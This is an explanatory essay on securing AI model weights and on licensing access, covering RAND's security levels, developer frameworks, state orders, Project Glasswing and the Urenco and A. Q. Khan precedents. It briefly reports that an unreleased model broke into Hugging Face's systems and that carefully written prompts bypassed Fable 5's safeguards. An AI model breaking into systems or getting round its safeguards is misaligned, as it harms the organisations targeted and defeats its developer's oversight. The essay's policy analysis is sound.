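Some plans rely on secure weights to preserve a developer's lead. A developer several months ahead can spend part of that time testing its models and fixing their faults. If a rival copies the weights, the lead shrinks or disappears, and the developer has a reason to hurry. *The Checklist*, a safety plan posted on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the weights of the first transformative AI systems will be among the world's most sought-after resources. It calls for defences against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. A commenter objected that this leaves out the attackers with the strongest reason to try.

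Other plans use security to deny dangerous models to particular groups. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, includes a nonproliferation policy modelled on controls over weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track advanced chips, and developers would guard their weights and build in safeguards against misuse. The main aim is to stop terrorists and other rogue actors. American export controls have had a related aim, to keep the strongest AI from rival states.

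A third idea is to concentrate development in one guarded project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how the US government might run one, without recommending that it do so. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at every cognitive task. The President might use the Defense Production Act to reserve so much computing power for the project that nobody else could train a leading model, although lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this. A single project would have fewer sites and staff to protect than several competing companies do, but anyone who took control of it would control all the leading models.

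Keeping models from criminals requires much less security than preserving a lead over a major power.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives developers and governments a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should withstand. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 specialists for the report.

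| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with the encryption keys in a managed system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and company insiders | Approval by several people, and software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
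| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and supervision of everyone who enters |

Each level includes the defences of the levels below it. RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

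The limit on how fast data can leave relies on the weights being large. A file the size of Kimi K3's weights, about 2.8 terabytes, would take 32 days to pass through a connection limited to one megabyte per second, yet that connection could carry well over 100,000 words of answers every second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be very useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and hinder legitimate work.

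The experts disagreed even more about the highest levels. Some believed that the SL3 defences would stop anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible.

A non-profit task force is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 to protect model weights from highly capable attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft standard puts the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Staff with the highest level of vetting would work there in pairs. These rules might make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres.

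### What developers have promised

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security standard that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. This "level 3" is on Anthropic's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3. At the time, Anthropic excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted the company from the threats the standard had to cover, reasoning that the model should add little to what such attackers could already do.

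In a roadmap updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic says it plans to maintain or improve these protections. It hopes to remain well protected against most attackers but says it cannot guarantee a particular level of security against future ones. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, though it had put less effort into the physical security that isolation would need.

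Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models can automate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level on its own, arguing that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. In the first version of the policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

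Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security slightly above SL2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but it expects defenders to adapt and thinks stronger security would hinder innovation too much. The framework recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 for one that could replace any of Google's AI research teams. Like Anthropic, Google says the whole field would have to adopt SL4.

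OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs and staff screening, but does not name a RAND level. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" threshold, even if the company never releases it. OpenAI was rewriting that older policy in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had found its forthcoming Astra model might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

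None of these three developers publicly commits, on its own, to stopping the most determined operations of the strongest states. Timing is also a problem for plans that depend on a lead, because a developer could have its most valuable model well before it has the security to protect it. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it is targeting July 2027 for a broad improvement in its own security, and the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

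### Why an order is different from a theft

RAND's security levels measure how hard it is to take weights without permission. A government with a lawful order does not have to overcome a lab's defences, because it can direct the order at people who already have permission to access the weights.

A closed-model developer has to decrypt its weights to serve its own customers, so it cannot easily say to a government that it does not have the key. Apple could say this about a locked iPhone in its dispute with the FBI, because it had designed the phone so that Apple would not have the key.

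Divided custody has a similar limit. A developer can split a key among five people so that any three must cooperate to use it. One bribed employee then cannot unlock the weights, and if only two of the five live in the host state, officials there cannot unlock them by giving orders to local staff. But the home state can order the company's managers to instruct all five, and can punish the company if they refuse.

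| | Criminals | Foreign intelligence services | Home state | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Makes a stolen disk useless | Helps, but the weights are exposed while the model runs | Little help, because the developer can decrypt the weights | Helps if the keys are abroad |
| Divided custody of keys | Stops a single dishonest employee | Means the service has to recruit several people | Little help, because the company can instruct every holder | Strong if too few holders are in the country |
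| Siting | Fewer sites are easier to guard | Keeps the weights away from territory the service controls | No help while the company remains under its authority | Strong if no usable copy is in the country |
| Staff vetting | Screens out some dishonest applicants | Makes it harder to place or recruit an insider | No help, and may add to the state's influence | Limited, because local staff must obey local law |

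A developer's best protection against a host state is choosing where to keep its models. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that even close allies may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. It recommends deciding which kinds of work can go to which countries. Training can happen far from customers, so a developer could train its models at home and send only older or weaker ones abroad. Foreign customers would then have a slower connection to its best models or no access to them.

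Moving its headquarters would not free a developer from home-state power, since the new country would gain similar authority over it. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker. Weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of acting against targets within their own borders.

Good security can even make an order easier to carry out. A developer that keeps its weights in one building, with a complete record of every copy, can tell a court exactly where they are.

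### The price of government help

RAND expected that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. A company cannot, for example, check job applicants against a government's secret intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information or new laws to vet staff well enough. An essay published by the American think tank IFP goes further and proposes a national sprint to SL5.

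How much influence the home state gains by helping to secure the weights depends on the kind of help. Warning the developer about a planned attack gives it very little. If the government decides who may work with the weights, it can remove the engineers who run the model. If it also owns the building and employs the guards, it can keep the developer out. The developer also could not count on the government's continued support. For example, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and later designated the company a supply chain risk.

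The draft SL5 standard would limit this dependence by keeping some decisions inside the company. Instead of relying on government clearances, the developer would sort its staff into five levels of trust, with stricter checks and monitoring at each level. Its own security officer would approve the buildings. Thiergart and colleagues call the staff vetting the strongest a private company can feasibly do, but they are unsure whether it would be enough.

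One reasonable reply is that a government should have influence over such powerful technology. A company's managers answer mainly to its owners, and a model that can automate research could give those managers power that no voter agreed to. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers of such models restrict what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with them. An elected government has a better claim to make some decisions about these models if the law limits its power and someone independent can enforce those limits.

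Hastings-Woodhouse describes how such limits could work in a government project. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models. Auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and staff could report concerns through a protected channel. The board would be an effective check only if the president could not easily replace its members.

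The American orders against Anthropic in 2026 suggest that Congress should create these checks before a government gets the weights. Agencies obeyed within days, while the courts took months to rule and then disagreed. A government that held the weights could have used them in the meantime. The case for government influence is therefore much stronger when independent checks already exist than when the government only promises them.

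### How excluded states might respond

Thiergart and colleagues expect rival states to have strong reasons either to acquire a model that can automate AI research or to stop others from having one. If theft becomes too difficult, these states can distil the model, threaten the developer's business or its host countries, sabotage its data centres, or spend more on their own programmes.

A developer can largely prevent distillation by keeping its best model for internal use. The draft SL5 standard assumes developers will increasingly have a commercial reason to do this, because a model that automates research may be worth more inside the company than as a product. But a state that could never buy access to the model would have less to lose by attacking the project.

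States already attack data centres in wartime. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The strikes show that encryption and vetting do not protect a data centre from physical attack, but given the claimed motive, they are poor evidence that a state would attack to slow a rival's AI research.

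*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that major powers could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that the projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but still open enough for rival governments to see their progress and interfere.

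If a government hides its lead behind SL5, the strongest possible security, it weakens the mutual threat that is supposed to prevent a race. A rival that could not see inside the project might also assume the worst and attack early. A government therefore cannot fully pursue both maximum security and deterrence through mutual threat.

Poor security would not solve this problem. A rival that steals a model narrows the gap, which may intensify the race, and criminals might exploit the same weaknesses. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both when states threaten sabotage and when the United States runs a national project to get ahead. They favour an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development. Anthropic says in its policy that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

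### Open-weight models and the value of secrecy

Securing a closed model's weights protects only the capabilities that the best downloadable model lacks. Google says it may recommend less security for a model if others with similar abilities and weaker protection are already public. The best open-weight models are months behind the leading closed ones. If the gap were eight months, even perfect security would keep a new capability from criminals for only about that long.

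An eight-month delay could still give defenders time to repair their software, which was the purpose of Anthropic's limited Mythos preview. But a nonproliferation plan that promised to deny access permanently would also have to stop other developers from publishing their weights.

The gap may be wider for the most dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones. In the government tests of July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network break-in far less often than the strongest closed models. If the same is true of other dangerous abilities, keeping weights secure would protect more than a general comparison of the models suggests.

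Automated research could also make a short lead more valuable. A stolen model normally falls behind because the thief lacks the people to build its successor. If the model can do those people's work, a thief with enough computing power might not need them. This is why Google recommends SL4 for such models despite the cost.

A developer can also lose its lead without losing its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, so a developer cannot secure them as it would a single file. An engineer can pass on some of them in a brief conversation.

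## What does this mean for plans that rely on licensing or shared access?

Anyone who shares a powerful model has to rely on conditions to prevent misuse. Developers forbid certain uses in their terms of use and release some models only to vetted users. Under more ambitious proposals, leading countries would offer access to AI, or a share of the profits from AI, to states that accept safety rules or give up building rival models.

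How much control the owner keeps depends on what the recipient gets. With hosted access, the owner can stop serving a user who breaks the rules. If the owner delivers weights that the recipient can run independently, it can withhold only later versions and support. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led project among allies and considers both arrangements. Users could reach the project's model directly over a network, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in a participating state, which would serve it to users. That organisation could keep running the model after a dispute with the project, but its own government could also order it to hand over the weights.

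### Terms of use

Terms of use work best against customers who would be harmed by losing access. A bank that has built its software around one developer's model would have to rebuild that software if it lost its account, while a criminal who wants help with a single attack can open another account under a false name.

Companies that distil a model without permission are in much the same position as the criminal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese developers and says the accounts broke the company's terms and regional restrictions. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so losing any one of them made little difference to the developers. Even if Anthropic had closed them all, the developers could still have trained on the answers they had already collected.

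Developers rely more on software than on contracts to control how their models are used. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2. Fable's safeguards block or limit its help in dangerous areas, so anyone who bypasses them gains some of the capabilities that vetted users have. The German Marshall Fund reports that the US export directive of June 2026 followed a demonstration that carefully written prompts could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5.

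Terms of use are weakest against the developer's own government. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could withhold little except future versions of Claude, while the Pentagon could punish Anthropic for insisting on its terms.

### Project Glasswing and vetted users

Project Glasswing, the limited Mythos preview, began in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model through Anthropic's service or large cloud platforms, so they did not need their own copies of the weights.

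By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, which suggests that expulsion would be a real penalty.

The vetting did not keep everyone else out. A few members of a private Discord chat reportedly got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, relays a Bloomberg report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information that hackers had taken from another company to guess where the model was. They had not used the model for cyberattacks, but they still had access about two weeks later.

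David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen, since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. One leak through a contractor does not show that China must have broken in already, as he also concluded, but he was right that each new member adds people who might share their access. The Discord group could use the model only while it stayed connected. If Anthropic had given each partner the weights, a similar leak could have been permanent.

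Anthropic has since limited how many people can use its least restricted models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which it expanded in October 2026, has three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming software flaws. Individuals can apply, and organisations have no default limit on users.
- **Red Team Access** allows authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, for up to 75 users.
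- **Specialized Access** allows tests on systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users. Existing Glasswing members move to this tier.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It normally keeps users' data for 30 days to look for misuse, but some customers are exempt, which will make any abuse by them harder to investigate afterwards.

A security firm that broke these rules might gain a new attack tool, but it would risk losing its access and its clients, and possibly being prosecuted. Selective release is therefore a much better safeguard than terms of use alone, at least against established companies. It is less reliable against a dishonest employee, who can gain personally while the employer suffers most of the consequences.

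Expulsion also becomes a weaker penalty as other developers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If they do, a user whom Anthropic expels could switch to a competitor's model.

### Offers to other states

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that support the coalition's strategy. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his comparison with "Atoms for Peace", a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

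That comparison is less encouraging than it sounds. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept the reactor and the plutonium.

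Later proposals rely more on benefits that the supplier can withdraw. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and the other founders would be close allies and countries essential to making chips. States outside the project that agreed not to train leading models would get cheap but restricted access to hosted models, a share of the equity, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

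A state could break this agreement by secretly training its own model, which nobody else could switch off. If the project found out, its members could end the state's access and stop trading AI products with it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a related scheme in which certified states would have to restrict their AI trade with uncertified ones. Such a penalty could hurt more than losing one supplier, but every member would have to give up some business to enforce it. Several of America's closest allies refused to do that during the Siberian pipeline dispute.

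The offer may also do little for the states that need help most. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers an organisation that would spread access to advanced models, but notes that societies face significant obstacles to benefiting from it. The paper questions whether spreading access would help underserved communities as much as other development projects.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has a more basic objection to the coalition strategy. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that if the United States races China to AGI, the only winners will be the machines. Sharing access with more countries would not answer this objection, because the coalition might still lose control of its own model. Forethought's project is at least an attempt to answer it, since a monopoly on the most advanced training would give its members time to slow down.

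### Urenco: sharing the product and keeping the design

States have shared a dangerous technology, the gas centrifuge, on strict conditions before. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs need. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier form drifts outwards, and a long series of centrifuges can raise the share of uranium-235 to a few percent for power stations or about 90 percent for bombs. Anyone who can enrich uranium for power stations has most of what they need to enrich it for bombs.

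In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together. According to Public Citizen, they set up Urenco the following year, partly to escape the American monopoly on enriched uranium in the West. The treaty, reproduced in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gave each country the right to an equal share in the joint companies. A committee with one member from each government had to agree unanimously before the companies could export equipment, license the technology abroad or choose a site for a major plant.

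The three governments promised not to compete with the joint companies in commercial centrifuge enrichment. They also promised not to use the technology to help any state without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and the Netherlands, acquire them. After ten years, any of the three could leave with a year's notice, but its duties on secrecy and weapons would continue until all three agreed on a replacement.

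Urenco later opened a plant in New Mexico. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes the centrifuges there and in Europe as "black boxes", meaning that in principle the companies that run the plants do not learn how the machines work. In practice, a few regulators and the people who assemble the centrifuges see some classified information. A 2011 agreement on further American plants allows only peaceful use, limits further transfers of the technology and requires each side to report any loss of secrets promptly (UK government, *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology*, 2012).

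The arrangement has lasted for more than 50 years, and Urenco now has over 50 customers in 20 countries. It shares different things with different parties, and each has a rough equivalent in AI:

| Recipient | What it gets from Urenco | Equivalent in AI | What it keeps if the relationship ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity company | Enriched uranium | Hosted access | Fuel already delivered |
| Country that hosts a plant | Centrifuges whose design stays secret | Weights locked inside secure hardware | The machines, but no help in replacing them |
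| Partner government | Access to the design | Readable weights and training methods | The knowledge, with a continuing duty of secrecy |

Urenco shows that states can share ownership and profits without giving every owner the secrets. Hibbs and Rengifo note that the governments, not the shareholders, are responsible for protecting the know-how. An international AI project could likewise sell equity widely and give very few people access to the weights.

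A black box protects model weights less well than it protects a centrifuge. Someone who opens a centrifuge still has to learn to make one from special materials to very fine tolerances, but someone who breaks into a box of weights has the whole model. Researchers have already defeated the protection on several secure chips, so a developer should assume that a determined host state could eventually extract the weights.

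### A. Q. Khan

The treaty did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, from stealing the designs. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge project, where he had access to secret documents. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and led its enrichment programme. His network later sold the technology, which also ended up in secret programmes in Libya and Iran.

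Pakistan needed several more years, and components from European suppliers, to get a plant working. The penalties were weak. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence, but he won on appeal because the authorities had not properly served him with the charges. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, then resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and Pakistan became useful again.

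No partner government had broken the treaty. Khan got in through a contractor, as one of the Mythos users reportedly did, and neither unanimous voting nor black boxes could have prevented that. Each company and country that helps run a shared model adds people who might copy it. A project that wants many members should therefore give most of them hosted access and keep readable weights at very few sites. A thief with the weights would not need years to build a plant, so the owner would have much less time to respond than Urenco's governments had.

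### When the supplier breaks the deal

Recipients can also lose access if the supplier's government intervenes. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop foreigners from using Fable 5, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the disruption. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a government can also restore access selectively and demand concessions from each country in return.

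Hosted access makes this problem worse. An owner can enforce its terms because it can withdraw the service quickly, but this also makes its promises less valuable. A state that disbands its own AI programme in exchange for access would need years to rebuild it, while the supplier can cut off access in an afternoon.

A simple condition shows how unreliable supply undermines enforcement. Suppose a licensee gains *b* a year from its access, discounts the future at a rate *r*, and faces a yearly risk *q* of losing access even if it behaves well. Breaking the terms once would bring a gain *g*, with a probability *s* that the supplier finds out and ends access for good. A licensee that cares only about these gains will keep the terms if:

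s × b / (r + q) > g

This example uses illustrative values of 80 for *b*, 0.05 for *r* and 0.5 for *s*. If *q* is 0.05, the licensee expects to lose 400 by cheating, so a gain of 100 is not worth it. If *q* is 1, it expects to lose only 38, so cheating for the same gain would leave it better off. The licensee must expect its access to last nearly three years on average for the threat of expulsion to outweigh that gain. A government that cuts off well-behaved users therefore also makes the remaining users more willing to cheat.

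Some states will respond by building alternatives. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) had already urged mid-sized economies to pool their computing power, staff and data to train competitive models. Training such models would be difficult even for a large group, because the paper put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent and the EU's at 5 percent.

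Urenco began as an alternative of this kind. It led France, which was not a member, to set up a rival enrichment consortium called Eurodif with Spain, Italy, Belgium and Iran. Iran lent the project about $1 billion, but after the 1979 revolution it fell out with France and never received any enriched uranium. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

### What could make access more reliable

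**Treaty guarantees.** Woodward and Rogoyski want enforceable promises of continued supply, like those governments negotiate for energy and defence. They also suggest that developers build systems that keep access open for allied cyber agencies and critical services when a government restricts everyone else. A treaty would make a cut-off more embarrassing and might discourage one over a minor dispute. But the supplier would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, which is the reason it would give for most cut-offs. Even the Treaty of Almelo lets a government block arbitration on security grounds.

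A notice period of a few months would let a hospital or a power company move to another model. But a developer cannot promise to keep serving a customer after the developer's government orders it to stop, so only that government can make the notice period reliable. Notice would also give a customer that was misusing the model more time to do so. A sensible agreement could require long notice for general policy changes and still allow immediate suspension of a particular user on evidence of misuse.

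A custodian in a neutral country could store a copy of the weights and release it if the supplier cut off access without good reason. Someone would have to decide what counts as a good reason, and the supplier would probably need its government's permission to send the weights abroad. The custodian would become a target for spies, and its own government could seize the copy. The copy would also become outdated, need chips to run on, and be impossible to take back once released.

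Forethought's project would reduce the risk from any one custodian by encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders. It suggests nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock the weights. But the data centres have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and half of the data centres would be in the United States, where the government could seize a running copy. Forethought proposes to guard against this with kill switches that every founder's leaders could use, but the switches would work only if the United States had not disabled them first.

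A supplier is less likely to cut off a country that can hurt it in return. The German Marshall Fund notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea play important roles in making chips. But the United States could switch off a model far faster than the Netherlands could hurt American AI by withholding lithography machines, and withholding them would also damage Dutch industry. Most countries have no comparable leverage. Foreign customers also provide much of the American developers' revenue, but the June directive showed that the government can overrule a company's commercial interests.

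Reciprocal dependence is the most promising of the four for the countries that have it, because it does not rely on a court or on the supplier's good faith. Most other countries would do better to bargain as a group and keep an open-weight model in reserve. Open-weight models could also face restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that in July 2026 the United States was considering restricting Chinese ones.

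### When licence terms are likely to hold

Licensees are likely to comply with licence terms when the owner can detect a breach and then withdraw something worth more to them than what they gained from it. They must also believe that they will keep their access if they comply. Vetted companies with hosted access to a model that keeps improving come closest to meeting these conditions. An ally that could depend on continued access would have similar reasons to comply, particularly if it also supplied something the owner needed.

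These conditions fail if the licensee can get a similar model elsewhere, needs to use the model only once, or expects a war to end its access anyway. They also weaken once the licensee has a copy it can run and adapt without the owner, as Russia found after it licensed the Su-27 to China.

An owner that wants its terms to last should therefore share a model's services before its weights. It should deliver readable weights only if it could accept the recipient using them without conditions. The owner's home government should reserve sudden cut-offs for users who have broken the rules.
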